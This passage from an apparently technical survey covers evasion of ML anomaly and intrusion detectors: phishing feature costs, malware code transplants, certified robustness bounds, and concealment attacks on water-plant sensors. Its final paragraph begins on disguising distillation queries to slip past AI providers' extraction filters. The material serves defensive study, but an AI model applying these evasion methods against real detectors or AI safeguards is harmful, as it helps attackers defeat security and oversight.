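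With the standard costs, the three most frequently changed features accounted for 82% to 96% of all edits in the lowest-cost evasions, depending on the classifier. For one of the boosted-tree classifiers, these features were where links lead, the certificate, and where forms send data.

Allagan and colleagues attribute this concentration largely to low costs, but one of their tests suggests that cost is only part of the reason. When they multiplied surface costs by four, a surface change cost as much as an infrastructure change and more than a semi-domain change, yet the same three features still received 82% of the edits. The classifier evidently relied on these features so heavily that changing them was still worthwhile at the higher cost.

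They also tested a set of eight features, mostly infrastructure but including the certificate. The median remained 2, and nearly every lowest-cost disguise began with the certificate. Under the strict costs, the phisher could not disguise 17% to 19% of sites from the tree-based classifiers within the budget of 18, though no site was impossible to disguise from logistic regression. In the impossible cases, the certificate already looked legitimate, so the phisher had no low-cost improvement left.

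The results depend on the costs that Allagan and colleagues chose. Randomly changing these costs by up to 20% left the median at 2, and doubling the surface costs doubled it to 4. Adding the costs is more questionable if they represent time, because a phisher can wait for a domain to age and for visitor traffic to grow during the same months. Two changes at 4 units each may then take no longer than one. For a phisher who cares only about the launch date, the total cost is that of the slowest change, as in the fourth row of the table of distances. For two quick edits on the same afternoon, the sum is a better measure of the work.

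The website collection dates from 2015 and lacks newer signals, such as visual similarity to a well-known site. The exact costs may therefore be out of date, even if changing a page is still cheaper than acquiring an established domain.

### The cost floor

Allagan and colleagues prove a limit they call the cost floor. Let c_min be the lowest cost of any single change, and let α be the share of detected sites that can evade detection with one change at that cost. The survival rate at a budget of c_min is at most 1 − α. If α is at least one half, the median minimum evasion cost is at most c_min.

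This holds because m(x₀), the cost of a site's cheapest disguise, can't exceed c_min if a single change costing c_min can disguise the site. Such sites make up a share α of the total, so at most 1 − α of all sites can still be detected when the attacker has a budget of c_min. If α is at least one half, then at least half of the sites have a minimum evasion cost of c_min or less, so the median is also at most c_min.

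The proof is elementary, as Allagan and colleagues acknowledge, and how much it limits evasion in practice depends on the measured value of α. With all 30 features and the standard prices, they report an α of 31% but don't name the classifier. Of the four classifiers, only logistic regression fits this figure, because more than three quarters of the sites survived a budget of 1 against each of the others. For a classifier with that α, the proposition guarantees that at most 69% of sites survive a budget of 1. It doesn't limit the median, because 31% is less than half, so the median of 2 is an experimental result. With seven surface features, α was 62% and the median was 1, as the proposition requires.

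They also conclude that no classifier can get past the floor unless the designer changes the features or their costs. But α depends on the classifier. If a classifier gives no weight to surface features, changes that cost 1 don't affect its output, so α is zero and evasion costs at least 3. Such a classifier can take the same 30 features as input, at the same costs, though it may catch fewer phishing sites. A designer can also lower the alarm threshold, which may prevent some sites from evading detection with a single change but causes more false alarms. Allagan and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5 in every test.

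The proof makes no assumption about how a detector works, so it applies to anomaly detectors too, but their values of α could be quite different. The four classifiers learned from labelled phishing sites, so removing a sign of phishing will usually help the attacker. The study doesn't test whether this also helps against an anomaly detector. It may not, because a perfect certificate on a day-old domain with no visitors might still be rare among benign sites.

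### Changing features and changing real objects

These cost functions apply to features, but attackers change packets, programs and web pages. The software that turns an object into features usually doesn't work in reverse. An attacker who has calculated the ideal feature values may not know how to build an object that has them, and there may be no such object. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call this the inverse feature-mapping problem in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*.

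Some combinations of feature values are impossible because the features depend on one another. Chernikova and Oprea (2019), in *FENCE*, ran an attack designed for images against a classifier of malicious web domains. It evaded the classifier 98% of the time at a distance of 20, but the feature values it produced were impossible. In one example, a single computer had made 15 connections to the domain. The attack changed the total to 233.56 connections and the average per computer to 59.94. The total must be a whole number, and with only one computer, the average must equal it.

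One evasion method searches for the feature that most influences the classifier's decision, changes it, and then recalculates every feature that depends on it. Against a classifier of botnet traffic, the method could change a verdict from malicious to benign by adding 12 network connections. Adding them changed several features at once, but would probably take the attacker very little effort.

Pierazzi and colleagues list four requirements for disguising a real object, such as a program. The attacker must have a way to make the edit, and the edited object must still do its work, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive routine processing, such as the removal of unused code. Researchers don't always check these requirements. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that researchers have not tested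 whether the altered traffic in existing attacks on real network packets still does any harm.

Pierazzi and colleagues tried to meet all four requirements with Android malware. Their target was DREBIN, a detector that records which permissions, web addresses and code components an app contains. Their program cuts working pieces of code out of harmless apps and inserts them into malicious ones. Each piece supplies a feature that the attacker wants, but it also brings other features with it, such as those of the code that it needs in order to run. If the attacker wants to add the change δ to the original features x₀, the result is:

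x = x₀ + δ + η

The extra term η contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These may raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually can't calculate their effect before building the app. In experiments with a collection of about 170,000 apps, the program still evaded both DREBIN and a version of DREBIN designed to be harder to evade.

They also prove that a real disguise can exist only if one exists in feature space, because the feature values of any real object that passes the detector are a solution in feature space. So if no permitted combination of features passes, no real disguise exists. This holds only if the researcher permits every combination that a real edit can produce. A researcher who treats a feature as unchangeable may overlook an edit that changes it as a side effect.

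The proof concerns whether a disguise exists, and it doesn't automatically carry over to costs. If transplanting a piece of code adds 20 features, a researcher who assigns a cost of 1 to each feature will put the total at 20, although the attacker makes only one transplant. A researcher searching in feature space might then find no way to disguise an app within a budget of 10, even though a single transplant would do it. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore consider a limit on feature-space distance less relevant to attacks on real objects. To measure a budget realistically, a researcher should assign costs to the edits that attackers make and then calculate how each edit changes the features.

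### Whether budgets stay the same

An attacker's budget can rise because attacks become more profitable. In the model by Dalvi and colleagues, a spammer who earns twice as much per successful message can spend twice as much on disguising it. Halving the cost of every edit is equivalent to doubling the budget. In the phishing study, this would let an attacker with a budget of 2 make the same edits as one with a budget of 4, and the survival rate would fall from about a quarter to 2% or 3% with no change to the detector.

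Attackers can also spread the cost of finding a disguise over many attacks. If the search costs D, each disguised attack costs c, and the attacker uses the method N times, the effort pays off when:

D/N + c < G

The 119,000 test messages in Lowd and Meek's experiment are a lot of work for one email. If the attacker sends ten million copies of the same advertisement, that is about one test message for every 84 copies. A detector that limits queries raises D, but this may have little effect on a large-scale attacker.

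Retraining the detector can force the attacker to search again. Dalvi and colleagues simulated repeated rounds in which a spammer added innocent-looking words and the filter then learned from the altered messages. The added words became common in spam, so the filter stopped treating them as innocent. After the spammer switched to other words, the filter gradually went back to treating the first ones as innocent, so they could work again. The filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

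Automation reduces the labour an attack requires. The program by Pierazzi and colleagues took only a few minutes on average to produce a disguised app. Specialists had to build the program, but each additional app then required little human work. The researchers argue that criminals could sell such disguises as a service.

AI agents might reduce the labour further by writing the program or adapting each attack individually. Neither the Android study nor the phishing study measures this. The Android program dates from 2019 and doesn't use AI agents. The phishing study prices each change by how long it takes to have an effect, without separating time spent working from time spent waiting.

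That distinction helps predict which changes agents could make easier. An agent that rewrites a phishing page in seconds would make surface changes easier, but it couldn't make a new domain six months old. The phisher would still have to buy an old domain or register one well before the attack.

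## When distance beyond the budget rules out evasion

If an attack starts too far from the benign region for the attacker's budget, no disguise will work.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has four premises:

1. The detector flags every input outside the benign region.
2. Each unit of movement in feature space costs the attacker at least p.
3. The attacker can spend no more than B.
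4. The attack lies more than B/p units from the benign region.

An attacker who has a budget of B and pays at least p per unit of distance can move the attack at most B/p units. If the benign region is farther away than that, every input the attacker can reach is outside it, so the detector flags the attack. In the earlier notation, m(x₀) is at least p times the distance to the benign region, which is more than B. For example, if each unit costs at least $2 and the attacker has $10, the attack can move at most 5 units. An attack that starts 7 units from the benign region would need at least $14 to reach it.

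The conclusion holds whether or not the changed attack still works. Some inputs within the attacker's reach will no longer work as attacks, and excluding them can only increase the change needed to evade detection.

The argument depends most on the premise that the detector flags everything outside the benign region. This is true by definition, because the benign region is the set of inputs that the detector accepts. A defender who relies on the definition must then measure the distance to that region, whose shape may be unknown. The defender can easily measure the distance to recorded benign inputs, but that distance rules out evasion only if the detector flags everything far from benign data. This is a much stronger claim, and it fails for many trained detectors, which accept some inputs that resemble no benign activity.

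The value of p also needs care. It must be the smallest amount of budget that any route uses per unit of distance, and a single edit, such as the Android code transplant, can change many features at once. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) describes a similar effect in network traffic. Its simulated attacker has a budget for the features it controls directly. The test then adjusts the features that depend on them, which can move further than the budget. Suppose a unit of direct change uses 1 unit of budget but can move the whole list of features by 3 units. Then p is 1/3, and a budget of 6 can move the list 18 units.

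### A certificate for one input

A defender can avoid mapping the benign region by limiting how fast the anomaly score changes. Suppose the score changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The smallest L for which this is true is the score's Lipschitz constant, named after the nineteenth-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. If cost is distance, an attacker with budget B can lower the score by at most L × B, so every input x within reach satisfies:

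s(x) ≥ s(x₀) − L × B

If s(x₀) is more than L × B above the threshold t, then s(x) is still above t and the detector still raises an alarm. The certificate can also be written as a distance:

r = (s(x₀) − t) / L

No change shorter than r evades the detector on this input. If each unit of distance uses at least p of the attacker's budget, evasion uses at least p × r.

For the earlier detector of packets and bytes, r matches the true distance for one flow but falls well below it for another. The detector's score is the Mahalanobis distance, which changes fastest along the falling diagonal, where benign flows have a standard deviation of only 0.316. L is therefore 1/0.316, or 3.16. The flow at (2, −2) scores 8.9 against a threshold of 3.0, so r is about 1.9, which equals the flow's true distance to the benign region. The flow at (6, 6) scores 6.2, so r is only 1.0. This certificate is correct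 but understates the true distance of 4.3, because the score falls much more slowly along the rising diagonal than L allows.

Neural networks make this problem worse. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), explains that multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid L for the whole network. However, the product is usually far too large. If each of ten layers can at most double the difference between two inputs, the product is 1,024, even if the whole network never increases the difference between any two inputs by that factor.

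The true slope of an ordinary network can be steep as well. In *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Béthune, Novello and colleagues (2023) trained a conventional network on five small datasets with two features each. The steepest slope they measured at the training points ranged from 27 to 1,421 across the datasets. With a slope of 1,421, an input that scores 1,000 points above the threshold may be only 0.7 units from evading detection, so a high score is weak evidence that the input is far from the benign region.

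### One-class networks with a known slope

Béthune and colleagues built a detector whose L is at most 1 by design. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix that can rotate or reflect it but not stretch it, and then sorts small groups of the resulting numbers. Neither operation can move two inputs further apart, so the whole network can't either.

They trained this network to estimate the signed distance to the edge of the benign data, which is positive inside and negative outside. The negative of this distance is an anomaly score. If the network learned the distance perfectly, an attack's score would equal m(x₀) with the threshold at zero, and the certificate would be exact.

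Training needs examples from outside the benign data, and a one-class detector has none. Béthune and colleagues therefore generate artificial ones:

1. They scatter points at random in a large box around the benign data. For tables of measurements, each side of the box is ten standard deviations long.
2. They train the network to separate the benign data from these points by as wide a gap in score as the limit on L allows.
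3. They move the artificial points towards the network's current boundary by following the slope of the score.
4. They train the network again on the moved points, and repeat.

The moved points matter because a random point in a large box is usually far from the boundary, so it gives the network little information about where the boundary should be.

If training goes badly, the score rises more slowly than the true distance and the certificates get smaller. They remain valid because the layers enforce the limit on L regardless of what the network has learned. Béthune and colleagues conclude that an attacker can disguise only anomalies that are already close to normal, while extreme ones may need an impractically large budget. This holds for distance from the region that the network accepts as normal. A poorly trained network may accept the wrong region, and an attack that already falls inside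 it would evade detection without being modified.

They tested the detector on images by treating one class as benign and the others as anomalies. Their measure, called AUROC, is the probability that a random anomaly looks less normal to the detector than a random benign image. A score of 50% is no better than guessing. The certified version is the lowest value that any changes within a given distance could produce. It allows benign images to change as well as anomalies, which suits accidental damage better than evasion. If only the anomalies can move, the same guarantee covers twice the distance:

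| Change allowed to both kinds of image | Equivalent budget if only anomalies move | Handwritten digits | Colour photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95.5% | 57.4% |
| 0.03 | 0.06 | 93.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.06 | 0.13 | 89.9% | 48.8% |
| 0.14 | 0.28 | 78.4% | 38.4% |
| 0.28 | 0.56 | 57.5% | 22.5% |

These budgets are small. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1, which is more than any budget in the table. The guarantee also varies widely around the average, depending on the digit. At the largest budget, it is 96.2% when the benign class is the digit 1 and 15.6% when it is the digit 5. On colour photographs, the detector is barely better than guessing even without an attack, so a certificate has little value there.

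The detector's results on tabular data are mixed. Its average rank over 19 datasets was 7.1 out of 15 methods, compared with 4.5 for the isolation forest. On web connections from a 1999 intrusion collection, described by three features, it averaged 67.5% with a spread of 37 points over 20 runs, while the isolation forest reached 99.96%. On email connections from the same collection, the two were close, with 87.1% for the new detector and 89.7% for the isolation forest. A defender might reasonably prefer an uncertified detector that catches nearly every attack to a certified one that sometimes fails to learn.

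Béthune and colleagues found only one earlier work with certified guarantees for detection, *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020). That paper addresses image classifiers that become confident about unfamiliar images after tiny changes to those images.

The more recent detector in *Differentiable Interval Bottlenecks for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Numerical Data* (2026) also loses some accuracy in return for a guarantee. It learns ranges of normal feature values and rebuilds each input from the ranges it falls in. Limiting the slope of the rebuilding network to about 1 provably bounds its output for inputs outside every range. The bound held for every such input in the tests, but the average AUROC fell from 0.908 to 0.851, and the unrestricted version remains the default.

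### Better certificates from convex scores

An evasion attacker changes only their own inputs, and only to get flagged inputs accepted. In *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks*, Pfrommer, Anderson and colleagues (2023) use this asymmetry to calculate larger robustness certificates for flagged inputs only. They list malware, malicious network traffic and financial fraud among the cases where the asymmetry applies.

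The network's score is a convex function of its input, so it never drops below its tangent at any point. As the input moves away from its original value, the score can't fall faster than its slope at the original input. The certificate can therefore use that slope instead of the steepest slope anywhere.

The Mahalanobis distance is convex, so this method works on the packets-and-bytes detector. At (6, 6) the score's slope is 0.73, and dividing the excess score of 3.1 by that slope gives a certificate of 4.3, which is the true distance. Dividing by the worst-case slope of 3.16 gave a certificate of only 1.0.

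The formula also works for different kinds of budget. For (2, −2), it certifies 1.9 units of straight-line distance, 2.64 units of total change across features, or 1.32 units of change in any single feature. All three values are exact in this example.

With a convex score, the inputs below any threshold form a single convex region, so the detector can't separate two clusters of benign users from an attack halfway between them. Pfrommer and colleagues therefore give the convex function extra inputs, which are each value's absolute distance from its average. This allows more complicated regions but can reduce the certificate by a factor of up to 1.41 for straight-line distance and 2 for total change.

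Their networks learn from labelled examples of both classes, so they aren't anomaly detectors in the strict sense, but the alarm threshold plays the same role. Lowering it enlarges every certificate but makes the detector flag more benign inputs. A detector that flagged every input would have infinite certificates but be useless.

### Certificates from random noise

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for a detector whose internal slopes are unknown. The defender makes many copies of an input, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and accepts the majority verdict. If the detector flags a share v of the noisy copies, the certificate is:

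r = σ × Φ⁻¹(v)

Here Φ⁻¹(v) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability v. With σ = 0.5 and 99% of copies flagged, r is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.2. Brau and colleagues point out that this is the Lipschitz certificate in another form. The noise smooths the detector's decisions so that Φ⁻¹(v) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, for any original detector.

This requires the defender to run the detector on many noisy copies of each input. The guarantee is only statistical, because the defender estimates v from those copies.

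Adding more noise can hide the anomaly, even though it would seem to give larger certificates. *Adversarially Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection Through Diffusion Model* (2024) identifies this as a major limitation of smoothing for anomaly detectors. If a defect is smaller than the noise, the detector can't tell a defective part from a good one. The study also found that the certified distance depends heavily on the alarm threshold, so it reports results for many thresholds.

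*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) certifies only changes to the features that the attacker controls, so its certificate does not cover an attacker who finds a way to change the others. The certificate also uses straight-line distance, which converts poorly into a limit on each feature. To cover a change of ε in each of k features, the certified radius r must be at least ε√k. With the 42 changeable features in Zaro's experiment, covering a change of just 0.1 in each requires an r of about 0.65.

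All these certificates show that a verdict is stable, not that it is right. If the detector misses an attack in its original form, there is no alarm to certify. A certificate can also be false if the program calculating it underestimates L. Brau and colleagues warn that a common method of estimating a layer's constant approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early makes certificates too large. They describe a flawed program that certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits against changes of up to 1.58, although researchers found many successful attacks within that distance.

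### A limit on every detector

A small certificate may mean that the detector is poor or that no detector could do better. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) shows how to calculate the best result any detector could achieve against an attacker with a given budget.

Their method pairs attacks with benign inputs. A pair counts if the attacker can turn the attack into an exact copy of the benign input within the budget and the attack still works afterwards. Each benign input can belong to only one pair. If a share q of attacks can be paired in this way, then for every detector:

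false-positive rate + miss rate ≥ q

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 attacks can be paired with benign inputs from a set of 1,000, so that q = 30%. The attacker turns each of the 300 into a copy of its partner. The detector now receives identical feature values from both, so it must give them the same verdict. It either flags both and raises a false alarm on the benign input, or accepts both and misses the attack. Each pair produces one error, so there are at least 300 errors. Because there are 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign inputs, the false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 30%.

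The defender can choose which kind of error the detector makes. If the defender tolerates a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector can flag 10 of the 300 pairs, but it then misses the other 290 attacks and catches at most 71% of all attacks. In general, a detector with false-positive rate α catches at most a fraction 1 − q + α of attacks.

The rule that each benign input belongs to only one pair is essential. If all 300 attacks could reach the same benign input and no others, the detector could stop them all by flagging that input, with only one false alarm. A good disguise must therefore imitate something benign users do often.

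Finding the largest possible q is a problem in optimal transport, which studies how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here a move has no penalty if it is within the budget and a penalty of 1 otherwise, so the best plan makes as many moves within the budget as possible. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends the bound to any rule about which inputs the attacker can turn into which others, so the bound also covers budgets in money and features the attacker can't change.

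If only the attacks move, the bound is exact. A detector that accepts a given region raises false alarms on benign inputs outside that region and misses attacks that can reach it within the budget. A theorem by Volker Strassen, which Dohmatob applies to this problem, implies that the smallest possible sum of the false alarm and miss rates equals the largest q. A detector designed with full knowledge of both populations can therefore get arbitrarily close to the bound.

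In the original version by Bhagoji and colleagues, the attacker can move inputs from both classes. Two inputs then count as a pair if the attacker can move them to the same point, so they may be up to twice the budget apart. With equal numbers of each class, the overall error rate is at least q/2.

The experiments compared the bound with the errors of networks trained on attacked images, the strongest practical defence at the time. They covered three image collections, using 2,000 images from each of two classes. The networks made more errors than the bound required, and the gap widened as the budget grew. Above a budget of 3.8 for handwritten digits, training stopped working, although the bound shows that better detection was still possible in principle.

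### A population of attacks

The best possible detector can perform far better than an ordinary anomaly detector. Suppose each input has 50 independent features, each with a standard normal distribution in benign data. Attacks have the same spread, but their average lies 5 units from the benign average in one direction. Both detectors have a false-positive rate of 1%, and the attacker can move each attack by 2 units.

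One detector is given the direction of the attacks and measures only how far each input lies in that direction. Benign inputs average 0 on this measurement, and the threshold is set at 2.33 to flag 1% of them. Attacks average 5, and 99.6% of them exceed the threshold. After the attacker moves each attack back by 2, they average 3, and the detector still catches 75% of them.

No detector can do better than 75% at this false-positive rate. The attacker can shift every attack back by 2, which leaves two normal distributions whose averages are 3 apart. The best test for separating them is a cutoff along the line between their averages. Bhagoji and colleagues prove a similar result for normal distributions in general. *Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* (2019) works out the best pairings for a single feature. In this example q is 13.4%, and the detector that reaches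 the bound has a threshold of 1.5, where the false-positive rate and the miss rate are both 6.7%. Without an attacker, the smallest possible sum of the two rates would be 1.2%.

The other detector scores each input by its distance from the benign centre. This is a natural choice for a designer who has only benign data, because they look the same in every direction and don't indicate where attacks will appear. The detector catches 44% of the original attacks but only 0.6% after the attacker moves them by 2 units.

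The difference comes from harmless variation in the other 49 features. As in the earlier example with 82 features, this variation puts a typical benign input far from the centre, at a distance of about √50, or 7.1, units. The attack's shift is at right angles to nearly all of this variation, so the two combine by Pythagoras's theorem. A shift of 5 units therefore puts a typical attack about √(50 + 25), or 8.7, units from the centre, only 1.6 units farther than a typical benign input.

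The detection threshold, which 1% of benign inputs exceed, is 8.73 units from the centre. Slightly more than half of the attacks already fall below it, and most of the rest are only just above it. An attack that moves 2 units straight towards the centre is still detected only if it starts at least 10.73 units away, and very few do. This helps the attacker because it moves all 50 features towards the centre, including those in which the attack was never unusual. If the attacker used the 2 units only to undo the shift, the detector would still catch about 8% of attacks.

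The effect grows with the number of features:

| Features | Threshold distance | Attacks caught | Caught after a budget of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 99% | 66% |
| 10 | 4.8 | 87% | 15% |
| 50 | 8.7 | 44% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 15.8 | 14% | 0.01% |

The detector that uses the direction catches 99.6% and 75% in every row. Adding features unrelated to the attack doesn't affect it, but each added feature enlarges the distance detector's benign region.

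These results are consistent with the argument from distance, which depends on how far an attack is from the edge of the region that the detector accepts. The average attack is 5 units from the benign centre, which is more than the budget of 2, but in 50 features the accepted region extends 8.7 units from the centre, so a point 5 units away is already well inside it. The 0.6% of attacks that are still detected are those that start more than 2 units outside the edge.

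A detector can still catch attacks despite the noise if they start far enough from the benign data. If the attacks were shifted by 10 units instead of 5, the distance detector in 50 features would still catch about 95% of them after the attacker used a budget of 2. When a detector measures distance relative to the benign spread, an attack that breaks a close relationship between features can easily be this far out, as the flow at (2, −2) was with only two features.

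The same example shows why the transport bound is hard to calculate from real data. A random attack and a random benign input are about 11 units apart in 50 features. A researcher with a few thousand of each would find almost no pairs within 2 units and might conclude that q is near zero, although it is 13.4% for the whole population. A bound calculated from a sample is correct for that sample but may be much too optimistic for new inputs.

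Detection also depends on how the shift is divided among the features. Suppose the attacker can change every feature by up to 1 unit, instead of moving 2 units in total, and the detector knows the direction of the attacks. If the whole shift of 5 is in one feature, the attacker can reduce it to 4, and the detector catches 95% of attacks. If the shift is spread evenly over 50 features, it is only 0.71 in each, so the attacker can remove it completely, and the detector flags the attacks no more often than benign inputs. Bhagoji and colleagues also observe that an attacker with a limit on each feature can erase any difference smaller than that limit, however useful the feature was for detection before the attack.

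## Features the attacker cannot change without losing the attack

Some features are fixed, meaning that the attacker cannot change them on any budget, or cannot change them without losing the attack's effect. A feature may be fixed for any of three reasons.

An attacker may be unable to change a feature because they have no access to it. In Zaro's experiment, the attacker cannot alter the server's replies, because the server sends them. An attacker who breaks into one pumping station cannot alter the readings from another.

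A protocol or a physical law may determine a feature's value. For example, a TCP connection, the usual kind on the internet, must begin with an exchange of three packets, and a pump that is off cannot be turning.

The attack's purpose may require it. A flood must send enough traffic to overwhelm a server, and a theft must move money.

Fixing a feature never makes evasion cheaper, because it only removes options. Write an input as (f, c), where f holds the fixed values and c the changeable ones. Evasion is impossible if even the best choice of c leaves the score above the threshold:

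min over c of s(f, c) > t

In the packets and bytes example, no choice of c brought the score below the threshold when the attack needed a packet count of 4. More often, some choice of c works, and the fixed feature only forces the attacker to move farther.

An attack's purpose rarely requires a feature to have one exact value. Suppose a server fails when it receives 100,000 packets per second, and a detector flags any source that sends more than 50 per second. An attacker can avoid the alarm by using 2,000 machines that each send 50. The total must still reach 100,000, so a detector that measures total traffic will detect the flood whichever machines send it. Similarly, a thief who wants $20,000 can make 40 transfers of $500, but the total taken from the account is still $20,000.

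### Sensors out of the attacker's reach

In a water system, sensors report tank levels, flows and pressures to a central computer, where an anomaly detector checks them. An attacker who disrupts the system can try to hide the damage by falsifying the readings. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tests how well this works when the attacker can falsify readings from only some of the sensors.

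The experiments used BATADAL, a simulated water network with 43 sensors, and WADI, a real test plant in Singapore with 82 sensors. The detector was an autoencoder trained on benign readings. Its score was the squared reconstruction error, averaged over all sensors and several consecutive readings.

The attacker had three methods. In a replay attack, the attacker sends readings recorded on an earlier, normal day. In a white-box search, the attacker finds the sensor with the largest reconstruction error, tries other values from its normal range, and repeats until the score is low enough. In the third method, which needs no knowledge of the detector's internals, the attacker trains a separate autoencoder on benign readings and uses it to make anomalous readings look normal.

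| Sensors the attacker can alter | Method | Attack readings flagged, BATADAL | Attack readings flagged, WADI |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 60% | 68% |
| All | Replay | 0% | 7% |
| All | White-box search | 14% | 7% |
| All | Attacker's autoencoder | 14% | 31% |
| Those on one controller | Replay | 36% | 64% |
| Those on one controller | White-box search | 34% | 12% |
| Those on one controller | Attacker's autoencoder | 34% | 36% |

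Replay works best with access to every sensor, because a complete set of old readings is consistent. A partial replay may combine yesterday's tank level with today's pump flow, which breaks the relationship between them. When Erba and colleagues varied the number of sensors on BATADAL, replaying only some of them usually made the detector raise more alarms than no disguise. The attacker needed at least 40 of the 43 to benefit. They conclude that replay fails below about 95% of sensors, but this contradicts their WADI results, where replaying three or more well-chosen sensors reduced detection.

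In the white-box search on WADI, altering 4 of the 82 sensors cut detection from 68% to 12%, and altering 15 worked as well as altering all 82.

One likely reason is that the detector averages the errors. Suppose an attack gives 4 sensors a squared error of 100 each and leaves the other 78 at 1. The average is 5.8. If the threshold is 3, the attacker can evade the detector by changing only those 4 readings to lower their errors. An attacker who could change only 4 readings would find it harder to hide an attack that disturbed every sensor slightly.

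These results also limit what a defender can infer from an attack's purpose. An attacker who wants a tank to overflow has to let the water rise, but the detector receives only the reported level. If the attacker controls that sensor, the attack's purpose doesn't constrain the reported level. Erba and colleagues tried five manipulations on the running plant. The detector caught four, but it caught none when the attacker had access to all the sensors and also falsified their readings.

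A defender might respond by protecting the most important sensor. Xaviar and Ardakanian (2025), in *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks*, study an attacker who cannot alter that sensor but can alter a few others. Their attack, BETA, targets detectors that predict each sensor's next reading from the recent readings of related sensors and use the gap between the predicted and actual readings as the anomaly score. By altering the related sensors' readings, the attacker can change the prediction for the protected sensor, and therefore its anomaly score.

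Suppose the protected sensor reads 10, and the detector predicts its reading by averaging five neighbours that all read 4. The gap is 6, and the detector flags any gap above 3. Raising all five neighbours by 3 raises the prediction to 7, so the protected reading passes. An attacker who controls only two neighbours must raise each by 7.5, which may be conspicuous.

BETA chooses which sensors to alter by estimating how strongly each one influences the verdict on the target. It can change each reading by at most a tenth of the sensor's range. Xaviar and Ardakanian tested it on air-quality sensors in Fresno, California, and on two water plants. They measured the share of correct verdicts on the target sensor:

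| Other sensors altered | Air quality (41 sensors) | Water treatment (51 sensors) | Water distribution (127 sensors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 84% | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | 68% | 88% |
| 6 | 25% | 38% | 62% |

Altering every air-quality sensor except the target reduced the detector's accuracy to 23%, and altering only six sensors reduced it almost as much. The attack was less effective against a second detector, which also models patterns over several time scales.

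Xaviar and Ardakanian conclude that protecting the target is "entirely ineffective" if its neighbours are unsecured. Their experiments don't establish this, because they include no attack on an unprotected target for comparison. The results for BETA also count both hidden anomalies and false alarms as successes, although only hiding an anomaly is evasion. Even random values can cause many errors. On the air-quality data, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, was 0.98 without an attack. It fell to 0.37 when five randomly chosen sensors reported random values and to 0.28 under BETA.

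The budget also treats all sensors as equally easy to compromise. Xaviar and Ardakanian acknowledge that the difficulty varies in practice, and that the attack may be less effective if the attacker cannot compromise some influential sensors.

### Trading effect for concealment

When the purpose requires a large total but no exact value, the attacker has to decide how much of the attack to give up. Let e(x) be the effect of a changed attack x, such as the number of bytes it sends or the amount of money it steals. The attacker can then solve another version of the evasion problem:

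maximise e(x) over all x, subject to s(x) ≤ t and c(x₀, x) ≤ B.

If the largest effect an attacker can achieve while evading the detector is too small to be useful, the defense has succeeded. Otherwise, the detector still reduces the harm.

Bilal, Tariq and Ahmed (2026), in *NOS-Gate*, set explicit limits on this trade for attacks from hacked household devices. Their detector runs on a home gateway, the box that connects a household to the internet. It can't read encrypted traffic, so it relies mainly on the timing and size of packets. The simulated attacker must meet three conditions:

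1. The traffic must carry at least a set number of bytes.
2. The gaps between packets must stay close to those of a benign device of the same type.
3. The attack must not add more than a set amount to the average delay of traffic sharing the connection.

The second condition uses the Wasserstein distance, which for two lists of equal length is the average absolute difference between their sorted values. If the attack's gaps are 10, 20 and 30 milliseconds and the benign gaps are all 50, the differences are 40, 30 and 20, so the distance is 30 milliseconds.

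A program starts with an undisguised attack and shifts its packets in time until the gaps between them are close enough to those in benign traffic. It adjusts packet sizes to maintain the number of bytes, then simulates the shared connection to measure the delay. If the delay is too long, the program sends less traffic and tries again. If it cannot satisfy all three conditions, it reports that the attack is infeasible.

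The share of infeasible attacks would show how severely the conditions restrict the attacker. Bilal and colleagues treat it as a main outcome, but their article gives no figures for it or for the three limits. The article therefore doesn't show how much traffic an attacker must give up for a given amount of concealment.

An attacker can also avoid the timing condition, which applies only to quarter-second windows with at least two packets because a single packet has no interval to measure. Sending one packet of 1,500 bytes, a common maximum, in every window produces 48 kilobits per second, about three times the load of the median benign flow in the simulation. The detector might still flag the unusual packet sizes.

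Bilal and colleagues ran 21 attacks in seven simulated homes, with each detector set to flag 0.1% of benign windows. NOS-Gate caught 20 attacks. Of the three other detectors, one caught 18 and two caught 16 each. Twenty-one attacks are too few to establish that NOS-Gate detects more than the next-best detector, which caught only two fewer.

The high detection rates may also be partly due to chance. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window, a harmless flow raises an alarm about once every four minutes. Bilal and colleagues measure detection time up to the first alarm. If they also count an attack as caught at its first alarm, and false alarms occur independently, an attack indistinguishable from benign traffic would have a 63% chance of being "caught" within 250 seconds. The gateway, however, slows a flow down only after alarms in three of the last eight windows, so an attacker who causes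 no more than two alarms in any two-second period avoids the slowdown.

A similar trade-off applies to distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on the answers of a more capable one. Distillation takes many questions, and companies that sell access to AI models use content filters to look for accounts that ask suspicious ones. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) reports earlier measurements of how disguising the questions affects their value. In each campaign, a small model was trained on 3,000 questions and answers and then tested on school mathematics.

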